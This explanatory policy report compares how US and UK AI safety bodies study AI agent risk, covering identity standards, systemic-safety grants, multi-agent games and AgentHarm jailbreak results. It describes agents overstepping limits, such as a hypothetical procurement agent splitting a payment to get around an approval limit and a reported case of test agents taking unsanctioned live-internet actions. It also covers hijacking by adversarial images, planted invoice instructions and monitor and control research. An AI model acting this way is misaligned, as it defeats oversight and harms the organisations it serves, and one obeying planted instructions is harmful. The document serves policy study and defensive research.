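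| The manager orders a cyberattack | No | CAISI excluded this form of misuse |
| Thousands of assistants overload a clinic's booking system | Unclear | Availability suffers, but no attacker or misbehaving model is involved |

The clinic is a borderline case because CAISI did ask about threats unique to multi-agent systems and, in another question, about managing risks when agents deal with other agents. Evidence about an attack that spreads from one assistant to the next would easily fit the request. But the clinic's trouble comes from two thousand separate assistants, all working properly, and a respondent would have to stretch the word "security" to include it.

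CAISI told respondents who were short of time to focus on nine of its questions. The nine did not include the question about threats to multi-agent systems or the one about barriers to adoption, even though adoption was a main reason for the exercise.

### Standards, protocols and identities

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the aim was for people to adopt agents "with confidence" and for agents from different companies to work together.

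The first strand is standards, the agreed requirements that companies can build to. Industry is to lead this work, while NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is open protocols, the shared rules that let one company's agent use another company's calendar. The National Science Foundation funds security work on such open-source projects. The third is research on agent security and identity, including security evaluations.

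Compatibility and security can conflict. An assistant that connects easily to a hundred services is more useful than one that connects to five, but every extra service is another place where an attacker might plant instructions. This is a good reason to develop the protocols and the security tests together.

The guidelines are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. CAISI planned sessions from April at which companies could describe barriers to adoption in their sectors, including finance.

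The work on identity addresses two problems that arise if the manager's assistant logs in with her password. The company can't tell from its records whether she or the assistant sent a particular message, and it can't cut off the assistant without locking her out too. Giving the assistant its own identity solves both problems. Authorization, the process of deciding what each identity may do, can then limit the assistant to a few tasks.

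In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. It asked for comments on how to identify, authorize and audit agents, and on controls against prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

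NIST staff used those responses to write the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. The principles would give each agent an identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access would be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and people would have to step in when the stakes rise. The agent would be unable to alter the record of its own actions.

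These principles are partly aimed at the "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. Agent hijacking often works this way, because the attacker has no right to send the manager's files but her assistant does. NIST's answer is to keep access decisions outside the model, so that fixed rules determine whether the assistant may open a folder, whatever instructions it has read. That would stop a planted email from giving the assistant new powers, but a hijacker could still abuse the powers the assistant needs for its ordinary work. For example, an assistant that may reply to outsiders and attach files can send them files they should not have without breaking any rule.

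Biometric Update reports that NIST says current standards and technology do not yet fully satisfy every principle. NIST plans demonstrations and then a detailed practice guide.

### What the centre had produced by December 2026

Ten months after the launch, the work on agents had produced principles, drafts and evaluations. The most developed guidance was the October document on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote its ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though companies that use such agents may also apply them. The practices range from preparation and monitoring to shutting down unwanted activity and reporting it. According to National Law Review, developers should assume, when they build controls, that agents will often find and exploit weak points.

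That guidance is about uninstructed actions, so it is of limited use to a company whose agent an outsider has hijacked. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, also objects that it leaves victims exposed. As a co-founder of a security company, he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is partly fair. The practices include coordination with affected parties, but they guide the organisation running the agent, and a company attacked by an escaped agent needs its own guidance.

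In November, NIST returned to hijacking and other attacks with a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). The 2025 edition covered attacks on machine learning in general, while the new draft concentrates on agents. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. NIST (2026) invited comments until 18 December. A common vocabulary would make results easier to compare, but it does not specify how secure a company's agent needs to be.

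The centre's name has changed more than its formal remit. Donald Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026 concerns wording rather than the centre's duties. The centre's workload has grown, though. The AI Action Plan had already added evaluations of Chinese models, and ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the October practices as a step towards the plan's recommendation on incident response. These changes did not give the centre power to enforce its advice.

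### Does the aim of adoption narrow the research?

An agency that wants more people to use agents has reason to concentrate on the dangers that worry customers. Hijacking is one of these dangers, because a company whose agent is hijacked may lose its own files. Other dangers mainly affect outsiders, or appear only after thousands of organisations have bought agents. They give each customer little reason to hesitate, so researchers who start from barriers to adoption could easily miss them.

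Such an agency might also come to prefer reassurance to bad news. The name "super intelligence" was meant to improve the public's view of AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which also mentions a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. Lutnick's account of the DeepSeek evaluation left out the fact that attackers can hijack American agents too.

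CAISI's research has been broader than this objection suggests. The January request included misaligned behaviour and mentioned the possibility of catastrophic harm. The October practices deal with agents that escape control while their developers are still training or testing them, often before there are customers to reassure. In July 2026 the centre and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which measured how well a Chinese model could attack computer networks. The assessment did not test hijacking, and it is hard to see how it would help sell agents.

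A better reply is that many of the most cautious customers are responsible for other people, so their worries include a good part of the public's. A hospital that leaks patients' records may face lawsuits and regulators, so it has reason to demand an agent that protects patients as well as the hospital. The same goes for a bank and its depositors.

This reply works only where the buyer of an agent is held responsible for the harm. In the example of the overloaded booking system, every patient gets the assistant she paid for, but the clinic bears the loss and may never have bought an agent.

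## The British case: protect the systems into which AI is deployed

British officials wanted researchers to study cases like the clinic's overloaded booking system. In 2024 UK AISI began to fund work on systemic AI safety. Its guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, defines this as safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the present and future risks of AI deployment. Model safety, in contrast, means making the models themselves safer, for example by testing them for harmful capabilities. A researcher working on systemic safety might leave the patients' email assistants alone and design a booking system that can handle two thousand requests a minute.

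In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, UK AISI used misinformation as an example to show applicants which projects were in scope. A project to help people trust legitimate digital content, even when AI output is often unreliable, was in scope, but a project to train models to produce more factual output was not. Both projects address the same harm, so scope depended on whether researchers intervened in the model or in the systems around it.

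### Why work on society as well as the model

Developers can improve only their own models, but marking news photographs so that readers can verify them helps against fakes from any model, including an open-weight model that a forger has altered. This is presumably why ministers, in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, gave the example of curbing fake images on the platforms that spread them.

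A model can also work perfectly and still contribute to a disaster. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI system to assign beds and lets its staff forget how to do it by hand. If the supplier's service fails, staff will struggle to assign beds even though the model never made a mistake. Testing the model would not give the hospital a backup plan. UK AISI listed such dependence as a form of overreliance and asked applicants what backup plans should look like.

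Work on infrastructure also makes model tests more useful. A test may show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but the danger depends on how well the target can withstand the attack. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* uses this example to show how the two kinds of research complement each other, and adds that defenders could use advanced AI too.

British ministers shared the American hope that safer AI would be adopted faster. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that he wanted to speed up adoption and that public trust was central to this. But the British definition also covers people who never chose to use AI, such as the clinic's receptionists.

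But this approach can make the wrong people pay. The clinic would have to buy a better booking system because of assistants that other companies built and its patients chose. Protecting society may be the fastest way to prevent harm, but it reduces the pressure on developers to prevent it themselves.

### Is "systemic" too broad?

UK AISI's sample projects covered ten sectors, from education to food, water and energy, and five cross-sector themes. Applicants could propose to retrain workers, screen orders for synthetic DNA or help judges assess evidence that AI may have generated. Almost any research on AI in use could qualify. The projects would have few methods in common, and it is hard to see how a panel could decide whether a study of trade unions mattered more than a tool for hospitals.

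UK AISI answered that the scope was "deliberately broad" because the first phase was exploratory. Officials wanted ideas from groups they knew little about or had underestimated. They planned to judge the phase mainly by whether it found promising directions for larger grants and gave the researchers a shared understanding of the field. Projects still had to address risks from the most advanced AI over the next two to five years and lead to results that somebody could act on.

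This is a reasonable defence of a small first round, since officials who choose a narrow topic before anyone has surveyed the field may choose the wrong one. But the defence holds only if they later use what they learned to narrow the search.

### From 300 applications to 20 projects

Michelle Donelan, Kyle's predecessor, announced the programme on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, with up to £8.5 million in funding. Shahar Avin, a researcher on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was to lead it with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute. Applications opened on 15 October. The government allotted £4 million to a first phase of about 20 projects, each worth up to £200,000, and promised the rest for later phases.

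Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the competition. More than 150 outside reviewers reduced over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed those. UK AISI then chose the final 20.

The government had planned to confirm the winners at the end of January 2025 and award the first grants in February. The public announcement, AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, is undated, but it uses the name AI Security Institute, which Kyle introduced on 14 February 2025, and it was online by 25 April. UK AISI therefore announced the awards between those dates, although it may have told the winners earlier. The institute expected results over the following 12 months.

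### What the institute asked about agents

UK AISI told applicants that agents might create risks when they interact with people, the outside world or one another, and that some risks might emerge only from a whole population of agents. It wanted to know which of these risks developers could not address before releasing a model.

One question was how to build identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring for agents. In the clinic example, identifiers could let the booking system recognise which patient each assistant represents and accept only one request per patient. Logs could help staff work out afterwards why two thousand assistants had written within the same minute. Staff could use real-time monitoring to notice the surge as it began and slow it down.

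These tools can threaten privacy. If a patient's assistant uses the same identifier everywhere, that identifier could reveal which clinics she contacts. UK AISI asked whether technology could allow monitoring while preserving privacy, and what automatic "circuit-breaking" controls might look like. NIST, in the US, proposed its own project on agent identity and auditing more than a year later.

UK AISI also wanted researchers to test existing theories of AI collusion in different sectors. Agents collude when they cooperate at other people's expense. For example, two landlords might each tell an agent to maximise rental income, and the agents might end up keeping rents high without either landlord asking for it. UK AISI warned that agents in finance could worsen collusion, unfair pricing and insider trading "potentially even without human intent".

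None of the questions about agents mentioned hijacking, but UK AISI went on to fund a team that studied it.

### The 20 projects

Six of the 20 projects concern AI agents, judging by their titles and UK AISI's short descriptions.

| Subject | Projects | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 6 | Operating systems, games, telecom networks, cooperation, information veracity, judicial decisions |
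| Particular sectors | 4 | Language models in clinics, investment, high-hazard industry, self-driving vehicles |
| Work and public services | 3 | Workplace skills and risks, training for people who work with machines, AI in the public sector |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 3 | Wearable devices, working out where a photo was taken, confidential use of models |
| Accountability and learning from failure | 2 | Investigating AI incidents, building resilience and accountability |
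| Disinformation | 1 | Public disorder during security incidents |
| Human decisions | 1 | Helping people with hard choices |

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford lead the project on agents that operate a computer. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Bibi describes plans to find ways to attack such agents, develop tests for them and work towards certifying them as safe.

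At Edinburgh, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen study agents in competitive and cooperative games. UK AISI hoped that research on games would show how competition or collusion could arise without anyone designing it. Yali Du at King's College London examines how well groups of agents cooperate.

A Leeds team led by Syed Zaidi studies agents that make strategic decisions in telecom networks. Cooperation matters because an agent managing one part of a network might improve its own results by shifting traffic onto the next part. Researchers from Oxford, McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila work on agents that help people judge whether information is true. At Ulster University, John Keers, Jun Liu and Niall McCarroll study the use of agents in judicial decision-making.

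Not every project in the portfolio stays within the boundary UK AISI drew. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang's project on hard choices aims to build AI that helps people decide according to their own values, and an Imperial College project is developing a more secure way to run models. Both are meant to improve the AI as well as the society around it. The misinformation example seems to have been guidance rather than a firm rule.

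### Hijacking an agent with a picture

The Oxford project is clearly linked to a paper on hijacking, *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges a "UK AISI Fast Grant" to Bibi, a co-author. The money almost certainly came from this programme, because the UK government's original call was named *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024). The paper first appeared in March 2025, around the time of the awards, so some of the work was probably complete before the grant began.

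The experiments tested agents that control a Windows computer by looking at screenshots. The attacker slightly alters part of an image, such as a desktop background or a social media post. The changes look harmless to a person but cause the model to output harmful commands. Because the image contains no readable instruction, a filter that searches text for suspicious requests would not detect the attack.

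Aichberger and colleagues used open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family in a simulated environment. They tried to make the agent either fill up the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. As in the American hijacking evaluation, they developed the attacks on one set of user requests and tested them on another. They also held out some screen layouts for testing.

Images designed for one request and one screen always worked on that pair but never on a new screen. Images designed for many combinations also worked on new requests and screens. They hijacked the agent every time when the model always chose its most likely output, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when its output varied more.

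In a more realistic trial, the agent had to find the social media site on its own before it saw the image. The attack's success rate was between 38% and 67% on screens that the researchers had not used to design it. They placed the malicious post at the top of the feed, which a real attacker could not always arrange.

An image designed for several models worked on them at least 90% of the time, but it failed on a related model that the researchers had left out. They also needed access to a model's inner workings to design the attack. The experiments therefore do not show that the same images would hijack agents based on closed commercial models.

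Aichberger and colleagues argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack that succeeded one time in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the image and infect other agents, but they did not test how an attack would spread. They recommend that, until better defences exist, people avoid these agents or run them on a virtual machine without sensitive data.

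This research would have fitted easily into CAISI's programme. It treats the agent as insecure software, and only the argument about hundreds of millions of users concerns society as a whole. Possible defences include a separate check that compares the user's request with the agent's next action but has no access to the screen. Blurring or cropping screenshots might weaken an attack, but it could also make the agent worse at its job.

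### When hundreds of agents share a resource

The work at King's College London is closer to the clinic example. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which many assistants share an online service that slows down if too many use it heavily. Each assistant can serve its user by taking more, but everyone suffers if they all do. Du is a co-author, and the paper acknowledges an EPSRC grant but doesn't name UK AISI. The paper probably came from her funded project, since the subjects closely match.

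The researchers asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for simple games. They told each model to favour either the player's own interests or those of the group. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which played the game. This produced 9,216 programs, and the researchers could easily test hundreds at once. The players were therefore fixed programs that reacted to the state of the game, not assistants with tools.

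In the public goods game, each of *n* players starts a round with one unit of money and may contribute it to a common fund. If *c* players contribute, everyone receives 2*c*/*n*, and anyone who kept their unit still has it. Everyone ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a game with 64 players, one who keeps their unit while the other 63 contribute ends up with almost 3.

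The collective risk game represents a disaster that players can prevent only if at least half of them pay towards prevention. In the common resource game, players harvest a resource such as a forest, which recovers if they harvest moderately but is permanently depleted if everyone takes as much as possible in a single round.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction to be selfish or collective. Users compared their results with those of others and tended to copy whoever had done better. The table gives the averages near the end of 100 simulations. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst total the players could have achieved, to 100%, the best.

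| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Some of this decline follows from the rules of the games. In a public goods game with four players, a player who contributes a unit gets half of it back. With 64 players, she gets back about 3%, so being selfish is much more advantageous. Users who copy the highest earners will therefore tend to become selfish whichever model they use.

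In a separate experiment, each model's strategies played only against others from the same model. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and collective instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only about half of the possible welfare, even when every user had asked for the collective good. A developer who tested only groups of four would have missed this problem. The results also depended on the model, since Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size.

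Real assistants could do better than these players, who were anonymous, could not communicate and had only two possible actions. Real services can also impose rules, such as the clinic's limit of one request per patient. Willis and colleagues treat their results as signs of risk, not forecasts, and recommend investigating reputations, communication and limits on what agents may do.

The other projects are harder to trace because UK AISI's grants page does not list their publications. The leads of the Edinburgh games project do not appear to have posted a preprint from it, though they may have published elsewhere.

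### Where the money went next

The government does not appear to have announced a second phase of the systemic grants. In May 2026, AISI's *Grants* page mentioned no new round and still described the 20 projects as in their delivery period, although the expected 12 months had passed. The page may have been out of date, since it still advertised a webinar from June 2025. But nothing public shows that UK AISI spent the remaining £4.5 million under the original programme.

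Much of the idea survived in the Challenge Fund, which the government launched on 5 March 2025 with £5 million. The fund supports work on protecting finance, healthcare and energy from AI failures, as well as on misuse and human control of AI systems. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the government presented the fund as part of the institute's new focus on security.

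The Challenge Fund gives officials more influence over the research. Shortlisted applicants revise their proposals with a member of UK AISI's staff and are paid as they reach agreed milestones. This makes it easier to direct money to the institute's priorities but harder to find problems its staff have not thought of, and finding such problems was a main purpose of the systemic grants.

The largest sum went to research on the models themselves. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million to study how to make AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. By early 2026 its funding had risen to £27 million, and it had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants could reach £1 million, five times the limit for a systemic safety project.

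The £27 million is nearly seven times the budget for the first systemic phase, but it does not directly measure the government's priorities, because companies, charities and foreign governments provided part of it, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Alignment Project also includes some systemic ideas. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design institutions and rules around AI systems that people already use.

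UK AISI first said that it would open another round of alignment funding in the summer. It later wrote on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but that it expects to offer other academic grants.

Research on interacting agents can also get money from a fund of up to $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $1 million for work on large populations of agents built and deployed by different organisations. ARIA is a British government research agency, so public bodies other than UK AISI are still involved in this work.

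### The Societal Resilience team and financial markets

UK AISI also set up a Societal Resilience team to monitor how people use advanced AI and advise the government on the risks. The team's work includes finding out where organisations use AI, with or without approval, and testing possible remedies. This work complements the institute's research on how agents behave.

The team has narrowed the subject in a way that the first grant programme did not. It chooses risks that current or near-term AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm and that researchers can realistically track and reduce. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities:

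- Critical overreliance, such as dependence on AI to manage energy grids or telecom networks.
- Emotional dependence on AI companions and other humanlike systems.
- Fraud and other crime that AI makes easier or more convincing.
- Instability in the financial system as agents make interconnected decisions.

These priorities partly address the complaint about breadth, but they do not seem to have come from the 20 projects. No project title mentions fraud or emotional dependence, and the only one about finance concerns a guide to investment strategies. UK AISI's staff may have learned from the projects in other ways, but it is hard to see the link that officials promised between exploratory grants and later priorities.

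In finance, the team fears that agents could increase volatility and contribute to crashes or liquidity crises, in which institutions cannot raise cash quickly enough to meet their obligations. Suppose ten investment funds each tell an agent to sell the same stock if its price falls by 5%, which would be a sensible instruction if only one fund used it. If bad news causes that fall, all ten agents sell at once. Their sales push the price down further, which prompts other agents to sell and buyers to withdraw.

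Ordinary trading programs can cause the same problem. Agents could make it worse if many of them run on the same few models and interpret news in similar ways. They could also make it harder to predict, because an agent has more freedom than a program with a fixed selling rule. UK AISI reports rising adoption of agents in financial services but does not estimate how much trading they do, so it is unclear how large the danger is now.

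A bank could not measure this risk by testing only its own agent, because it would also need to know what its competitors' agents were likely to do. Competitors have good reason to keep that secret. A financial regulator could collect the information from all the banks and run a joint simulation, but UK AISI has no power to demand the information.

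## How the UK institute divides agent risk in its research agenda

The Societal Resilience team's work on trading agents is a small part of UK AISI's work on agents. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, shows that several other teams share the rest. It sets out six areas of risk, two programmes on measurement and three on solutions, and none of the eleven is specifically about agents.

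Agents appear under many headings in UK AISI's research agenda because the institute chooses its subjects by type of harm, and an agent is a type of product. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to tackle.

The Safeguard Analysis team, which tests the protections around AI systems, studies attacks by outsiders. It groups prompt injection, data poisoning and model poisoning as "third-party attacks". In model poisoning, an attacker alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The team also studies users who direct agents to do harm.

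The Autonomous Systems team studies the risk of agents taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. It investigates whether models could get round the measures meant to control them, and how inclined they are to try. The Control team develops measures to control models, such as having one model monitor another, and the Alignment team looks for ways to stop models from attempting harm.

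The institute assigns coordination among sub-agents to its Capabilities Post-Training team, which tries to get the best performance out of a model so that the institute does not underestimate what the model can do. The team wants to study groups of agents because they may behave in ways a single agent does not.

### One wrong payment, several teams

The cause of an AI agent's mistake determines which British researchers would be interested in it. Suppose a hospital's procurement agent, which checks suppliers' invoices against orders and pays them, sends £40,000 to the wrong account. The hospital would have to find out why before it could tell which researchers would study the case.

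| Cause of the payment | Teams that study such cases | What they would test |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice contained instructions for the agent | Safeguard Analysis | Whether planted text can redirect a payment |
| A clerk told the agent to pay a company she secretly owns | Safeguard Analysis, Criminal Misuse | Whether the model refuses |
| The agent guessed a missing account number to meet a deadline | Autonomous Systems, Control, Alignment | Whether it exceeds its instructions, and whether a monitor notices |
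| Each of two sub-agents left it to the other to check the account | Capabilities Post-Training | How well the sub-agents coordinate |

The forged invoice clearly belongs to one team, while the clerk's case is split between two. The Criminal Misuse team had already tested whether models give advice on crimes such as embezzlement, but only with single requests and written answers. A clerk who has an agent make the payment is closer to what the Safeguard Analysis team tests.

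The guessed account number, a case of misaligned behaviour, is harder to assign to a team. The Autonomous Systems team concentrates on catastrophic harm and attempts to escape human control, while the Control team works mainly on AI systems inside the companies that develop them. A hospital's loss of £40,000 would be a low priority for both. The sub-agents' mix-up is also hard to assign, because the Capabilities Post-Training team studies coordination mainly to find out what agents can achieve and would see the lost money as a sign of poor performance.

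### AgentHarm and the dishonest user

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) describes a public benchmark that UK AISI built with the security company Gray Swan AI. The benchmark measures whether an agent refuses a harmful request and, if it doesn't, how much of the task it completes.

The researchers wrote ten basic tasks for each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each of the 110 tasks has four versions, detailed or open-ended and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. The agent must use between two and eight tools per task, all of them harmless imitations. The researchers kept 30% of the tasks private so that developers could not train models on them.

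Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport and the harmless one is to report a lost passport to a consulate. If an agent completes only the harmless task, it more likely refused the harmful one than lacked the skill to do it.

Small programs check each step, such as whether the agent sent money to the right card number. The harm score is the average share of checks the agent passes. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is about the right subject. As in AgentDojo, an unsafe model can still get a low score. GPT-3.5 Turbo often made up details or used tools in the wrong order, which lowered its score without making it more likely to refuse.

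Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 15 models from five companies. They first made each request plainly, then repeated it with a jailbreak adapted from one for chatbots. They tuned the jailbreak mainly on one task and used the same one on every model.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Requests refused | Harm score, jailbreak | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82% | 1% | 81% | 0% |
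| GPT-4o | 48% | 49% | 73% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 78% | 56% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 85% | 69% | 17% |

Some models carried out harmful tasks without a jailbreak. The researchers suggest that training a chatbot to refuse harmful questions may not fully carry over to agents, which receive orders rather than questions. The jailbreak did not make the agents less competent. The jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, the same as on the harmless ones.

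A simple defence seemed to work well on GPT-4o. When the developer's instructions included one to refuse harmful requests, the model's score under the jailbreak fell from 73% to about 10%. But the researchers had not designed the jailbreak to overcome that instruction, and they note that a better-adapted one might succeed. The instruction made almost no difference to the jailbreak's effect on Mistral Large 2.

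All these scores describe models from 2024 that developers have since replaced. The tasks were deliberately easy, written in English and limited to one message from the user. The test remained useful, and by May 2025 UK AISI was running it, including the private tasks, on new models before their release.

In AgentHarm, the harmful request always comes from the user, so it measures misuse rather than hijacking. A model that refused every task in AgentHarm could still be easy to hijack, because an attacker's instruction need not look harmful. "Pay this invoice to the supplier's new account" is an ordinary request in a procurement office, but it is dangerous when a stranger wrote it. Training a model to recognise harmful requests would not help it notice who wrote them. Conversely, an agent that ignored every instruction in an invoice might still do whatever a dishonest clerk told it.

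### Agents in the Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI gave a fuller public account of its testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are evolving. The report's chapter on agents is about what they can do. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Better scaffolds also added almost 40% to the average success rate on one public software test in late 2024.

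The chapter on safeguards concerns misuse and defines safeguards as measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a system, which excludes the forged invoice. The testers found a way to jailbreak every system they tried, though some had become much harder to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, but more than seven hours with another released six months later. Other kinds of request were often much easier to get through, so the hospital probably couldn't count on equally strong protection against a clerk's fraud.

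One result in that chapter probably bears on hijacking. The May 2025 agenda described a public contest as the first bug bounty (a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws) to focus on agent hijacking. The December report draws on an "Agent Security Challenge", which appears to be the same contest. UK AISI compared each model's score on a test of general ability with how often attacks on it succeeded. The R² was 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. UK AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them. The result supports this only indirectly, because the comparison didn't measure effort.

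A separate chapter, on society, covers agents that move money. The researchers examined more than 1,000 public connectors that let models use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than just read data. This finding relies on what publishers claimed about their own connectors and doesn't show how many people used them. A hospital assessing its procurement agent would have to combine three chapters and still wouldn't find a hijacking rate.

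### What changed in 2026

UK AISI does not appear to have revised its agenda. AISI's *Blog*, which lists posts up to 26 October 2026, includes no new version. But the institute has reorganised its teams. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement, describes a Red Team with sub-teams for Alignment, Misuse and Control. The sub-teams share methods, tools and findings, and many of their projects draw on all three.

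The Misuse sub-team seems to be the old Safeguard Analysis team under a new name. In late 2025, AISI advertised for people to help that team protect systems from "abuse by bad actors". A year later, AISI's *Misuse Red Team* used nearly the same sentence but listed misaligned AI systems alongside bad actors. The new name fits cases where the user abuses the system better than it fits agent hijacking, where the user is the victim.

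The subjects of the institute's posts also changed. AISI lists seven Red Team posts from 2025. Six are about safeguards, open-weight models or data poisoning, and one is about misaligned models. It lists another seven from 2026, up to 23 November. One is about jailbreaking, and the other six are about models that cheat, sabotage work or exceed their instructions, or about the monitors meant to detect them.

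That comparison exaggerates the shift, because in 2025 UK AISI published four more posts under a separate Control label, on subjects that the Red Team now covers. With those included, posts on agents' own misbehaviour were outnumbered six to five in 2025 but were in the majority by six to one in 2026. The institute was already studying such misbehaviour, but the subject now makes up a far larger share of the Red Team's publications.

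Neither hijacking nor prompt injection appears in any of the 18 titles. UK AISI has worked on the subject, including in joint red teaming with the Americans, and the Misuse sub-team lists third-party attacks on agents among its publications. The blog also leaves out some papers, and the institute keeps sensitive research private. But the sample projects in the September 2026 advertisement cover data poisoning, automated attacks on safeguards and monitoring for misuse, and none covers prompt injection. On the public evidence, hijacking has become a smaller part of the British programme while more agents are gaining the ability to make payments.

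UK AISI also set out to create its first team with agents in its name. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an AISI advertisement with a deadline of 8 March 2026, describes risk models for agents as far less developed than those for cyber-attacks or for chemical and biological weapons. The new team would work out step by step how an agent could cause harm, then tell the red teams which tests would be most informative. It would start with how people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI systems. The sample projects include a long cyberattack by an agent and a model that deceives its developer, but the advertisement does not mention hijacking.

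### Is it better to divide the problem?

Each cause needs its own remedy, which is a strong reason to have separate teams. Teaching a model to refuse fraud may stop a clerk who asks for help with it, but not a forged invoice that contains instructions for the agent. Keeping instructions apart from data helps with the invoice, but not with an agent that guesses account numbers. The research methods differ too. A red teamer needs to find only one jailbreak that works, while someone studying misaligned behaviour may have to run a model thousands of times to observe a rare action.

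A single team responsible for all agent risk might also have no clear limits, because it would cover most of the institute's work. Developers now sell most leading models for use as agents, and UK AISI uses agents in its tests of cyber-attacks, self-replication and biological design.

The division works less well when hijacking and misaligned behaviour combine. Suppose the forged invoice tells the procurement agent to pay £40,000 to a new account, but the agent may pay only £25,000 without approval. The agent makes two payments of £20,000, which the attacker never suggested. A hijacking test would record that the attack succeeded but might miss that the agent split the payment to get around the limit. A test for misaligned behaviour would not include the forged invoice, so the agent might never have a reason to split a payment. Both teams could do their jobs properly and still miss that a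 hijacked agent will evade its employer's limits on the attacker's behalf.

AISI disclosed that in July 2026 agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The agents also tried prompt injection on other people's AI programs, according to Information Security Buzz. This was a mixed case, because the owners of those programs faced an attack by an outsider while the institute faced misbehaviour by the agents it was testing.

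Some defences work whatever the cause of the failure. If a second person must approve every payment to a new account, the hospital has a good chance of stopping a bad payment, whether it comes from the forged invoice, the dishonest clerk, the guess or the sub-agents' mistake. The Control team studies such restrictions for AI systems that might turn against their developers, and CAISI recommends similar ones against hijackers under the name "least privilege". It would make sense for the British teams to keep studying causes separately but test these restrictions together, with planted instructions and unprompted misbehaviour in the same trial. The shared Red Team makes such a trial easier to arrange than it was in 2025, though UK AISI has not announced one.

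## The international assessments: the AI Safety Report and joint government tests

UK AISI also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Like the institute's own agenda, the report has no chapter on agents. It treats them mostly as something that makes existing risks worse, so it discusses them in sections on capabilities, malfunctions, cyberattacks and safeguards.

### Evidence put before governments

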